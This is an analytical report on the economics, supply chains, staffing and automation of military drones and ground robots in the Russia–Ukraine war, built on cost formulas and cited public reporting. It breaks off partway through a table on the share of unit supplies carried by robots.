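Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 when a country has built one million of them, and the cost falls by 20 percent each time the total number built doubles. It will cost $400 at two million, $320 at four million and $256 at eight million. Unless annual output keeps rising, each doubling takes longer than the last. At a steady two million drones a year, the first takes six months, the second a year and the third two years.

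Nobody has published the price of one unchanged FPV model alongside the number built, so we can't tell whether FPVs follow the law closely. The available prices suggest they follow it only partly. Jajcay's estimate of $500 a sortie dates from 2024 and 2025, and Tollast also wrote of several hundred dollars per drone in late 2025, after Ukraine had built millions. Designs change every few weeks, so workers must keep learning new steps.

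Most of an FPV drone's cost is probably in parts that its maker buys from other companies. Suppose $350 of a $500 drone is parts and $150 is assembly and overheads. If assembly and overheads fall by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, three doublings reduce them to $77 and the drone's total cost to $427, a saving of 15 percent. The parts may get cheaper too, but that depends on their makers' own learning curves, and a shortage can raise prices however many units those makers have built.

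Ground robots may have become cheaper. A study by the KSE Institute, Brave1 and Defense Builder, cited by Asia Times, found that Ukraine's market for them grew 488 percent in 2025. If that figure measures spending, the average robot became about a fifth cheaper, because spending rose nearly sixfold while the reported number of robots rose 7.5 times. A shift toward smaller models could also explain the drop.

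Contract totals are a poor guide to unit prices. The agency signed UAH 333.6 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). In October the ministry said its drone orders in recent months were about 5.5 times those of a year earlier, according to Ukrinform. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that the average price fell by almost two-thirds, but the ratios cover different periods, and the agency may have bought more cheap drones and fewer expensive ones.

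### The cost of a hit

A cheap drone that usually misses can be an expensive weapon. If each drone has a chance s of success, an army needs 1/s drones on average for each hit, so

cost per hit = unit price / s

A $500 drone that succeeds 30 percent of the time costs about $1,670 per hit. Cutting its price by a fifth would lower this to $1,330, but might take a doubling of output. Raising its success rate to 37.5 percent would have the same effect, and a better antenna or a more careful pilot might achieve that within a week.

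The formula also shows how much an improvement is worth. A camera module that raises the success rate from 30 to 45 percent is worth adding to a $500 drone if it costs less than $250, and to a $5,000 drone if it costs less than $2,500. Makers of expensive drones therefore have more reason to add features, which raises the price of their drones further.

A hit does not always destroy the target, and the formula leaves out the crew's time and the risk they run on every launch. Both omissions make unreliable drones look better than they are.

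### Magnets, batteries, sensors and chips

A factory can finish only as many drones as its scarcest part allows. With 10,000 frames, 36,000 motors and 8,000 cameras, it can complete 8,000 quadcopters, and more frames would not help. Substituting a part is seldom quick. Manufacturers in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) said that changing a single component can require retesting the drone, adapting its software and adjusting the production line.

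The magnets in a drone's motors are the clearest case of dependence on China. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnet, and about 90 percent of the world's output of these magnets comes from China, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Mining the rare earths elsewhere does not end this dependence, because Chinese plants still do most of the later processing. Ten million quadcopters, with four motors each, need 200 to 600 tonnes of magnets. Electric cars and wind turbines use far more, so drone production alone would not strain the supply. But drone makers have to compete with these larger buyers, and Chinese officials can refuse them export licences.

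Battery supply has a similar weakness. China refines roughly two-thirds of the world's lithium and makes more than 70 percent of the graphite material for battery anodes. A country could assemble its own battery packs and still depend on Chinese refineries for the materials in the cells. In December 2024 China withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. Tollast counts this among several attempts by the Chinese state to exploit its position.

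China restricts exports of germanium, which manufacturers use in thermal camera sensors. The more sensitive infrared detectors on larger drones use indium antimonide or mercury cadmium telluride, and only a handful of Western plants make them. Those plants take years to expand, so a large American order would face delays even if China lifted its export restrictions.

Chips are a more scattered problem. Flight controllers use fairly ordinary processors, and China dominates production of these older types of chip. Tollast notes that Russia's Molniya drone contains the STM32F405, a processor also common in the flight controllers of small quadcopters, so Russia and Ukraine compete for some of the same commercial parts. In June 2026 Ukrainian manufacturers listed microelectronics, satellite-navigation modules, inertial sensors and flight-control chips among the hardest things to buy, and they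 also lacked some explosives. Russia seems to be planning to avoid a shortage of explosives, since Ukrainian intelligence believes it intends to make 7.8 million drone warheads in 2026 to go with 7.3 million FPVs and its other drones.

China has severely limited exports of drone components to Russia and Ukraine since 2023, but enforcement is uneven. Reporters and the research group Nordsint posed as buyers for The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?* and found Chinese companies willing to supply parts for Russian military drones. Tollast found that more components were flowing to Russia while China tightened controls on exports to Ukraine, including closer scrutiny of magnets. He thought the restrictions might not threaten Ukraine's drone production in the near term, and worried more about NATO countries that want to build drones without Chinese parts.

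Some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as the Chinese version, but using them raises the price of the whole drone by a smaller factor. If a $500 drone has one $30 part whose replacement costs $300, the drone's price rises to $770. At a 30 percent success rate, the cost per hit rises from about $1,670 to $2,570. If five such parts need replacing, the drone costs $1,850 and each hit about $6,200.

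Ukraine has reduced its dependence on China for finished parts. Molloy reports a deliberate shift to local products, including a Ukrainian-made replacement for the Mavic that soldiers call the "Shmavik". Manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that up to 40 percent of their components still come from China, depending on the company. That figure probably understates the dependence, because a motor wound in Kyiv can contain a Chinese magnet. CSIS says nearly every uncrewed system on both sides contains something from a Chinese factory or refinery. Local assembly protects a company from late motor shipments, but it offers only short-term protection against a ban on magnet exports.

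### The fibre shortage of 2026

The fibre-optic drones that now dominate in the National Guard use a material that cost very little a year earlier. One of Molloy's interviewees said his company built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, or $2,000 a kilometre. By 2025, fibre cost $4 or $5 a kilometre. Learning cannot explain this fall, because at Wright's rate of a 20 percent drop in cost per doubling of output, production would have had to double about 28 times, a more than 200-million-fold increase. The company had presumably been buying a specialised cable in tiny amounts, while later makers bought ordinary Chinese telecom fibre in bulk and wound it onto their own spools.

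Russia adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024, before Ukraine did, and Syrskyi said in January 2026 that Ukraine was still "catching up". Molloy puts the usual range in January at 15 to 25 km and reports later cases of 40 to 50 km. Longer ranges require more fibre per drone, and both armies were also building more drones. Russia also had to import more fibre after Ukrainian attacks in spring 2025 stopped its only fibre factory, in Saransk. The plant made about four million kilometres a year at full capacity, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*.

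Data centre operators compete with drone makers for optical fibre. Data centres took less than 5 percent of the world's fibre in 2024, but their demand grew by about 76 percent in 2025, and they will probably take 30 percent by 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society. AI companies need huge numbers of short links between processors. Both these links and drone spools need a type of fibre called G.657A because it tolerates tight bends. Some Chinese manufacturers switched production to G.657A from the standard telecom type, G.652D, which caused a shortage of G.652D as well. Meta and others have signed multi-year supply agreements, and the large Chinese producers have orders into early 2027.

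The price of fibre-optic cable for drones rose sharply in early 2026. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4–5 a kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30, which forced manufacturers to fill existing contracts at a loss. In November the *Financial Times* gave a similar range, from about $4 in the spring to nearly $30 for high-quality fibre, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. But much of the increase must have come before the summer, because a soldier quoted by DroneXL (2026) in May said his unit had once paid $300 for a 50-kilometre spool and was now paying "easily $2,500".

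Other reports give price increases of 2.5 to ten times, partly because they describe different products. The lowest figures come from Russian telecom companies and cable makers, whose suppliers raised prices by 2.5 to 4 times, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China*. The highest comes from BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian drone company, in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. The soldier's spool works out at $50 a kilometre, well above the price of bare fibre, because its price also covers winding, testing and delivery.

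Higher prices have not yet brought much more supply. Factories draw fibre from thick glass rods called preforms, and only a few Chinese companies can make these in large quantities. China produces more than half of the world's fibre, and Ukraine produces none. Analysts at Huatai Securities, a Chinese investment bank cited by UNN, expect sales of fibre for drones to rise from about 57 million km in 2025 to 146 million km in 2026. At 20 km each, that would be enough for 7.3 million drones across all users, including Russia and Ukraine. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* notes that fighters in the Sahel now use fibre-optic drones too.

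Russia is better placed than Ukraine to get fibre. A Ukrainian trader told the *Financial Times* that Russia buys centrally, in large lots and directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine's orders come from hundreds of companies and middlemen. Many Ukrainian makers buy through intermediaries in the Gulf states. Russia has secured about 60 million km of fibre, according to Tom's Hardware, 15 times the yearly capacity of the Saransk plant. China's export controls are not the cause of the shortage, because China does not classify fibre itself as a dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses). If China changed the classification, the controls could make the shortage much worse.

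The price rise changes which drone is the better buy. Earlier figures from Jajcay's team suggested that a fibre cable might raise the success rate from 43 percent to 68 percent at best. The table applies those rates to a $500 drone with 20 km of fibre and ignores any saving on radio equipment.

| Drone | Price | Success rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
| Fibre at $4 a kilometre | $580 | 68% | $850 |
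| Fibre at $30 a kilometre | $1,100 | 68% | $1,620 |

On these assumptions, a fibre drone costs more per hit than a radio drone once fibre exceeds about $14.50 a kilometre. But the radio drone's success rate depends heavily on local jamming, and where it falls below 31 percent, the fibre drone is cheaper per hit even at $30 a kilometre. If Brovdi's range of 20 to 40 percent is right, this is the case along much of the front. A sensible army would therefore save its fibre for heavily jammed sectors and targets inside buildings, and use radio elsewhere.

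The cost of fibre makes longer flights harder to justify. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of drone maker TAF Industries, said that fibre for one 30-kilometre drone can cost almost $1,000. Some manufacturers are considering Starlink terminals instead, which Militarnyi reports can now cost less than a spool of fibre. Starlink solves the fibre supply problem, but the drone then uses a radio link again, which fibre avoids, and depends on a foreign company's satellites.

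### American and European production

Western armies still buy very few small drones by Ukrainian standards. Tollast reports that the British Army had received about 3,000 FPVs in August 2025 and that the US military ordered 10,000 that year, some of them for training. Ukraine's forces would have used up the British drones in half a day and the American ones in a day and a half. NATO members together bought only tens of thousands in 2025. The three leading American makers of small multirotor drones together made about 48,000 a year, which Ukraine would use in roughly a week, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000.

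American drones also cost far more. The US Army's 2026 budget included sets of six small drones with a ground controller and goggles at $34,846 a set, or about $5,800 per drone including the shared equipment. Small orders are one reason. An American executive told Tollast that prices near Ukraine's would be hard to reach without Chinese components unless production increased enormously. American law bars the Pentagon from using drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or several other parts, and companies have struggled to find replacements for some of them.

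The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme tries to solve this with large, predictable orders. In December 2025 the Pentagon asked industry to prepare to supply roughly 340,000 small attack drones over two years, for about $1 billion. Companies compete in rounds, the first of which began in February 2026. The plan was to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first round, with delivery by July, and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last.

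Those prices imply that each doubling in the number of drones cuts the price by almost exactly 20 percent, the same rate as for Wright's aeroplanes. Going from 30,000 drones to 340,000 is three and a half doublings, over which the price falls from $5,000 to $2,300. The Pentagon may not have calculated it this way, but the target is not absurd. It is more doubtful that the law will hold when several companies share the orders, since each learns mainly from the drones it builds itself. Magnets and sensors may also not get cheaper at the same rate. Even if everything goes to plan, 340,000 drones is about two weeks of the output Firsov estimates for Ukraine.

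A $2,300 American drone that never missed would still cost more per hit than a $500 drone that misses 70 percent of the time. But this comparison slightly understates the American drone's advantages. A force fighting across an ocean has to ship the drones that miss as well as those that hit, and each launch occupies a crew. The $500 price also depends on Chinese parts, which an army at war with China could not buy.

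European countries are trying to learn from Ukraine as well as fund it. Britain and Latvia lead a coalition that aims to supply Ukraine with a million drones, a goal Tollast considers very difficult without Chinese components. Britain has also agreed with Ukraine to build some models jointly, and Poland has turned to Taiwan for drones and possible joint production. An EU–Ukraine drone alliance began work in September 2026. These arrangements can spread designs and assembly methods fairly quickly, but they will have to cover magnets, sensors and batteries if Europe wants an independent supply.

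### Where money runs out first

Money has usually been the tighter limit on Ukraine's production of ordinary radio-controlled FPVs. Ukraine built about three million FPVs in 2025, and by January 2026 its manufacturers said they could make more than eight million a year. Molloy writes that output could double in 2026 if international funding continued. Companies that want orders have some reason to exaggerate their capacity, but exaggeration alone can't explain a gap this large. At $500 each, another million FPVs would cost $500 million.

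The same gap exists for long-range drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the country's capacity to build them at about $25 billion. The procurement agency's drone contracts for the first half of 2026 came to about $7.4 billion at the June exchange rate. *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) puts the total at $8 billion. At that pace the agency would spend around $15 billion in a year on drones of every kind. Even if it spent all of this on long-range drones, 40 percent of the capacity would be idle. Other state bodies and donors also buy drones, which makes the gap smaller, but the largest item in the agency's contracts is FPVs, not long-range drones.

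Money also has to arrive in time. In October, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused, according to Powers. Factories need the money in hand to buy motors, so funding that arrives in December cannot pay for drones earlier in the year. Once the money is there, purchasing can be quick. Drones already in stock reach units in an average of nine days through the state's online marketplace, Euromaidan Press reports.

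The ground-robot target looks less constrained by money. At $22,000 each, 50,000 robots would cost $1.1 billion, about 7 percent of what the agency is on course to spend on drones. By July the ministry had ordered 22,000 robots but said only that "thousands" had arrived. The delay then was probably in building and fitting out the robots rather than paying for them.

Extra money raises the output of fibre-optic drones much less while the supply of preforms is fixed. To equip four million drones with 20 km of fibre each, Ukraine would need 80 million km. That much fibre would have cost $320 million at $4 a kilometre but costs $2.4 billion at $30. The additional $2.1 billion would otherwise buy about four million radio-controlled FPVs. Together with Russia's 60 million km, Ukraine's 80 million would use up nearly all the fibre that Huatai expects drone makers worldwide to buy this year. Ukraine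 could get its share only by outbidding other customers, and Russia or a data-centre company might bid more.

A rich country preparing for a war with China could pay for the drones but might not be able to get the parts, which is the opposite of Ukraine's problem. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials. The magnets, at least, would take little space, since 60 tonnes would be enough for the motors of a million quadcopters even at the top of CSIS's range. They also do not go out of date when an enemy changes its jamming frequencies.

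## How many people does an uncrewed force need?

A basic Ukrainian drone team has three people: a pilot, a spotter and a technician, according to Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*. The manufacturer RSI Europe describes a similar FPV crew, led by a navigator who takes target data from the operations centre and guides the pilot by landmarks, sometimes toward a target the pilot never sees. The crew's explosives engineer mounts and connects the warhead.

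Many more people work behind each crew. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, gives the most detailed public staffing table, for a detachment of the elite Russian drone organisation Rubicon. The detachment has 474 posts. Its teams add up to 62 drone crews of three to seven people, or 244 people in all. The other 230 command, plan, run radar and jammers, maintain communications, handle munitions, repair equipment and evacuate the wounded. Real numbers may be lower, because in April 2025 Rubicon's detachments had filled only about 85 percent of their posts.

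Piloting five ground robots takes ten people, according to an officer of Ukraine's 32nd Mechanized Brigade with the call sign "Witcher", because a route lasts 4 to 18 hours and pilots have to relieve each other (RBC-Ukraine, *Steel instead of soldiers*, 2026). These are the best figures for ground robots, but they leave out the people who program and prepare the robots. The 110th Brigade's robot company is also recruiting mechanics and specialists in electronics and communications, according to the army's 1st Recruitment Center. No Ukrainian robot company seems to have published its full headcount. MilitaryLand (2025) lists one at 80 to 250 people, but that is a generic range for a military company.

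The US Air Force counts people per combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for an MQ-9 patrol and 260 for a Global Hawk patrol, including some 160 image analysts. These figures date from when the Air Force still flew the MQ-9's predecessor.

| Unit | People | What they operate |
|---|---|---|
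| Ukrainian drone team | 3 | One drone at a time |
| 32nd Brigade, pilots only | 10 | Five ground robots |
| Rubicon detachment | 474 | 62 drone crews |
| MQ-9 patrol | about 170 | One aircraft always in the air |

The comparison understates how many people small drones need, because covering 24 hours with three-person teams on eight-hour shifts would take at least nine people. Few of the 170 people on an MQ-9 patrol fly the aircraft. Keeping a pilot and a sensor operator on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes eight or nine people working 40 hours each. Most of the others maintain the aircraft or handle the intelligence it collects. The MQ-9 also needs a separate crew near the runway for takeoff and landing, according to AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*.

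Staffing also grows with the length of the front. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that in summer 2025, a Russian army covering 32 km assigned 458 people to strike-drone work within 10 km of the front, or about 14 per kilometre. By autumn, the larger grouping that included this army had about 1,700 drone crews, or about 5,100 people at three per crew. Rubicon has nearly one other person for every crew member. At that ratio, the grouping would have about 10,000 drone staff.

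### Finding and training the operators

The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, to 117 in January 2026 and 230 in May, according to Bidochko. Monthly missions rose from 7,500 to 14,000 between January and May, so the average unit ran 64 missions in January and 61 in May. Nearly all the growth in missions came from new units, each of which needed its own operators. If each new unit had only ten pilots, enough for five robots, the 113 units added in those four months would have needed 1,130 pilots.

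Training has lagged behind. razomua.media's *Ground Drone Operator at GUR* says that the 3rd Assault Brigade's school has trained a little over 150 people since launching its full course, and that the army lacks official posts for robot operators. The defence ministry had certified seven private schools by mid-2026, but Euromaidan Press reports a shortage of experienced instructors, and a manufacturer says ground-robot crews have no simulators like those for FPV pilots. Many units therefore lose robots while learning to use them.

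Flying drones have a more established training system. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes 51 days of basic military training followed by five weeks at a drone centre. Recruits for the Azov Corps then spend three to four weeks on a particular type of drone, so a new pilot trains for 15 to 16 weeks before beginning to shadow a crew at the front. Every stage needs instructors, who must stay current with the fighting. Those at one centre practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month.

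Interviewees told Matlack and Gill that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Nobody has measured this, and some interviewees sell training, but the large differences between crews make it plausible that skill matters a great deal.

Russia wants to expand its drone branch from 87,000 people at the end of 2025 to 165,000 by the end of 2026, but it has struggled to find enough recruits. An analyst told the Kyiv Independent that a drive to recruit students reached only 16 percent of its target in four months. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has lowered its standards and taken experienced teams from ordinary regiments, which weakens those regiments. FPRI notes that Ukraine's elite drone units weakened its brigades in the same way.

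Staff shortages can occur even when the work is far from the fighting. In 2019, the US Air Force had 919 sensor operators to fill 1,277 authorised posts for its large drones, a gap of 28 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

### Hunting the crews

Killing a crew does more lasting damage than shooting down its drone. Ukraine's online marketplace delivers a drone from stock in nine days on average, while training a new pilot takes about four months.

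Rubicon attacks drone teams and supply routes well behind the front. It also targets operators and electronic warfare equipment, according to a study by the British think tank RUSI quoted in Forces News' *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says*. Around Kostyantynivka in early 2026, Russian forces prioritized attacks on supply over combat. They hunted operators, attacked ground robots and set drone ambushes beside the roads, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

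Crews are hard to hide and slow to move. Watling found that a reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes and that the team's signals reveal its position. FPV pilots have to stay still while flying, and Russian forces can find even those who use fibre-optic cable.

Russia benefits from driving Ukrainian drone pilots back, even if it does not kill them. An FPV drone with a range of 15 km can reach 10 km beyond the front if its pilot is 5 km behind it, but only 5 km beyond if the pilot has retreated to 10 km. Watling says this pressure has already shortened the effective range of Ukrainian FPVs, which now make most of their kills within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions.

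The number of operators Ukraine loses is unknown. Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) says that one unnamed brigade reportedly lost 70 percent of its operators in a week. After such a loss, a brigade with 100 operators would need 70 replacements at once, but people who started basic training that week would arrive about four months later.

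Ground-robot pilots are usually safer because their robots move slowly enough for them to work from the brigade's rear. Only a small maintenance team has to dig in farther forward.

### How much labour does a robot save?

A robot saves people only if the work it replaces is greater than the work it creates:

people saved = labour replaced − labour added

The same subtraction works for exposure, the hours people spend within reach of enemy fire. The two results can differ greatly, so they need separate calculations.

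By May 2026 Witcher's unit had completed more than 500 missions and delivered 130 tons, which he equates to about 2,500 trips by infantry. The average mission therefore carried 260 kg and replaced five trips by soldiers carrying 52 kg each. The unit had lost 38 robots, a rate of 7.6 percent per completed mission, near the bottom of the earlier national estimate of 7 to 17 percent.

Suppose the five soldiers each spend six hours walking to the position and back, and a robot takes four. Both need a truck to bring the load to the starting point, so the table leaves the truck out. Apart from the load, the number of pilots and the loss rate, the figures are assumptions.

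| Work for one delivery of 260 kg | Labour (hours) | Exposure (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Five soldiers walk for six hours each | 30 | 30 |
| Two pilots take turns for four hours | 8 | 0 |
| Two people unload, test and launch the robot | 2 | 1 |
| Technicians charge, check and repair it | 8 | 0 |
| Technicians fit out replacements (40 hours per lost robot) | 3 | 0 |
| Three people recover a stuck robot (four hours, one mission in 20) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
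| Total with the robot | 21.6 | 1.6 |

The robot reduces exposure by 95 percent but labour by only 28 percent. If mud or lost signals stretch the same trip to 12 hours, the pilots' time triples and total labour rises to 37.6 hours, more than the soldiers would have needed, but exposure stays at 1.6 hours. The robot saves labour only if the trip takes less than about eight hours.

The unit's overall record suggests that robots reduced the number of people needed only slightly, if at all. It got its first robots in September 2025, so 2,500 infantry trips works out at about ten a day. If a soldier could make such a trip every other day, the robots did the work of about 20 people. The unit's own staff may well have been as large as the group it replaced, since it began with six people, was growing into a company, and needs two pilots per robot as well as technicians. RAND's *Robots Just Captured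 a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs but lets the operator survive when the robot is destroyed.

Recovering stranded robots can expose soldiers to enough danger to offset much of the safety gained by using them. Witcher and two comrades once went out to restart two stuck robots, missed their vehicle when the fog lifted, came under rocket fire, and had to walk 15 km to get out. If they were in danger for 24 hours, their combined exposure was 72 person-hours, as much as two or three robot missions save. Russian forces also land drones beside stranded robots to ambush anyone who comes to collect the robots.

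A count of hours also doesn't show who does the work. An army cannot quickly turn infantrymen into electronics technicians, and Witcher says that specialists are harder to find than robots. But his unit includes a soldier with gout, and he wants to recruit veterans and people with health problems as pilots. If they could not have served in the infantry, assigning them to robots does not reduce the number of riflemen.

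### How control links limit the number of robots

The hours in the table are based on the pilot staying connected to the robot throughout the trip. Radio is the simplest link, but at the frequencies that carry video it needs a nearly clear path. On flat ground, the curve of the Earth would block the signal between a robot's one-metre antenna and a ten-metre mast at about 17 km. Trees, buildings and hills usually cut this range to a few kilometres. Jamming shortens the range further, and neighbouring crews have to share the available frequencies. According to FPRI, Russia's 6th Army has made antennas, signal repeaters and satellite terminals priority targets for its drones.

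A satellite link removes most of the distance problem. It may delay the video by two seconds. In that time, a robot at 15 km/h travels about 8 metres and an FPV at 100 km/h travels about 56, so a pilot can drive a robot from the rear but would probably crash an FPV. Trees, jamming and limited video capacity can interrupt Starlink. Terminals in the same area share the satellites' capacity, so video may get worse as more robots connect.

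Jammers cannot affect a fibre-optic cable, but shrapnel, explosions and rough ground can cut it. The cable also suits one-way trips much better than return journeys, since a returning robot has to avoid the cable it laid on the way out. Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of Brave1, told Altman (2026), in *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal*, that very few ground robots have one.

An airborne relay is a drone that receives the pilot's signal and passes it on from above the trees. At 200 metres, its horizon is far beyond the end of most supply routes. But wind, jamming and interceptors can bring it down, and a quadcopter that can stay on station for 30 to 40 minutes would need eight to ten flights to cover a five-hour robot mission. In the example above, a three-person crew flying a relay for four hours would add 12 hours of labour, turning the robot's saving of 8.4 hours into a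 loss of 3.6. One relay can serve several robots, but only if they travel in the same area at the same time.

Slow robots are especially vulnerable to interruptions. If a link fails at random once every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance of an interruption is about 2.5 percent for a 15-minute FPV flight, 39 percent for a five-hour robot mission and 83 percent for an 18-hour one. A robot can stop and wait when interrupted, whereas an FPV crashes, but a robot waiting on an open road is an easy target.

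A second communications link helps if the two fail for different reasons. If each is down 10 percent of the time and failures are independent, both are down only 1 percent of the time. A jammer that covers both sets of frequencies would remove most of this benefit. Bidochko reports that the Kyiv School of Economics Institute considers automatic switching between links an immediate priority.

### Can one person control several machines?

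Drones generally still need one operator each, as Bidochko notes. If the head of Ark Robotics is right that at most 1 percent of systems in combat are truly autonomous, full autonomy has saved little labour so far. But a machine does not need full autonomy to save a pilot's time. If it needs attention for a fraction f of its mission, one person can handle at most

n = 1/f

machines, provided that they never need help at the same moment.

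One pilot can handle several bombers on long flights because each bomber needs the pilot only briefly. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five drones to one pilot. Software flies each bomber to a target 35 to 60 km away, which takes more than 25 minutes, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up the strike. If that takes five minutes of a 55-minute mission, one pilot could in theory handle at most 11 bombers. Using five leaves time for delays, and the unit can stagger the strikes so that they do not overlap. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering says its software lets one operator run several reconnaissance drones, with the operator only turning the cameras.

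Ground robots are much further behind. DevDroid's robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a signal, and then the operator takes over again. Suppose better software eventually handled 70 percent of the driving, so that one operator could in theory supervise three robots. If each robot needed help at random times, two or more would need it at once about 22 percent of the time. A robot that waits for help in the contested zone may not survive, so an army would probably want spare operators.

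Automating the steering also leaves most of the staff in place. If each of Rubicon's 62 crews has one pilot and software let a pilot handle five drones, a detachment would need 13 pilots instead of 62, which would cut its staff by about 10 percent. On an MQ-9 patrol, replacing both the pilot and the sensor operator would cut staff by only about 5 percent. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary, argues that software can let a force grow much faster than its number of soldiers. But it also puts the staff of an older large drone at as many as 150 to 200 people, including maintenance and targeting crews, most of whom would still be needed.

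Better accuracy may save more labour than putting one pilot in charge of several drones. In 2025, CSIS reported that automatic navigation raised success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and often cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. A crew that launches two drones per target instead of eight can attack four times as many targets, even if each drone still needs its own pilot. The Fourth Law, which makes automatic targeting modules, claims a smaller improvement, of two to four times.

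Experienced pilots are less enthusiastic. An officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never use automatic lock-on against most targets if they could keep the video feed, because lock-on makes the pilots much less effective. Most operators thought it worked best on objects with regular outlines, such as antennas, air-defence systems and other drones. These accounts are compatible if automatic guidance mainly helps beginners and crews who would otherwise lose the signal. An elite regiment would then gain much less from it than a new one.

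People still have to plan routes, arm drones, charge batteries, maintain communications links, repair damage and train replacements. Some attempts at automation create more work. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots takes more people. Automating loading and unloading, which the Kyiv School of Economics Institute also recommends, could be more useful because soldiers do much of that work near the front, while the pilot is often in the rear.

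## Which soldiers' jobs have machines taken over so far?

Drones now do much of the striking and observing along Ukraine's front, and in some units ground robots carry most of the supplies over the last few kilometres. Infantry still clear the trenches and buildings. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, says infantry now performs 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That figure is hard to interpret, because machines may have taken over the scouting, carrying and most of the shooting for a soldier posted in a cellar, but the army still needs him there.

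### Striking and observing

The Ukrainian military says its drones hit more than two million targets between January and mid-November 2026 and killed or seriously wounded over 320,000 Russian soldiers. Hits peaked in October at more than 257,000, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). The defence minister claimed about 820,000 video-confirmed strikes for all of 2025, but the two counts may follow different rules.

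Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the damaged ones.

Drones have not fully replaced artillery. FPVs do not work in bad weather, and most drones carry too little explosive to break a well-built dugout, so Ukrainian planners prefer laser-guided shells for those targets. Officers in drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPVs very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives. Drones therefore account for a large share of the killing partly because other weapons are in short supply.

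Watling considers constant observation the biggest change of the war. Drone video reaches every level of command, and Ukrainian operators can see far more targets than they can hit. But strong wind, bad weather and interceptors open gaps in the coverage. Electronic eavesdropping and acoustic sensors fill some of these gaps, but they mainly detect radios and drones, so a few men on foot who keep quiet can still get through.

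### Carrying supplies

The best national figures cover ground robots. Units log each supply or evacuation mission in Delta, the army's battle-management software, and staff at Brave1 verify it. The table gives the defence ministry's latest counts for 2026, from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), with daily averages added.

| Month | Missions | Per day |
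|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The ministry has trimmed its summer figures slightly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* cites the ministry's September release, which listed 16,664 missions for June, 19,940 for July and 25,143 for August. In July, the outlet had put the June total at 16,676. Monthly missions have more than quadrupled since January, but month-on-month growth slowed from 26 percent in August to 13 percent in September and 10 percent in October.

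The ministry does not report supply and evacuation missions separately or publish the weight delivered, but Farrell writes that the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. If missions averaged 260 kg, as they did in Witcher's unit, they would have delivered about 45,000 tonnes over the ten months.

Russia claims more than half as much. Lieutenant General Vladimir Konovalov, chief of staff of Russian military logistics, said in November that Russian ground robots had delivered over 25,000 tonnes in 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Наземные роботы ВС России доставили свыше 25 тысяч тонн грузов* (2026). At 260 kg a trip, that would take about 96,000 missions. Bidochko writes that Russia's programme runs far fewer missions than Ukraine's, so the general may have exaggerated, or his total may include heavier loads on safer routes.

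Only a few Ukrainian units report what share of their supplies robots carry. The highest figures come from Bidochko, from Rivero's article for the Modern War Institute, and from a BBC report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026).

| Unit or place | Share of supplies carried by ground robots | Source |
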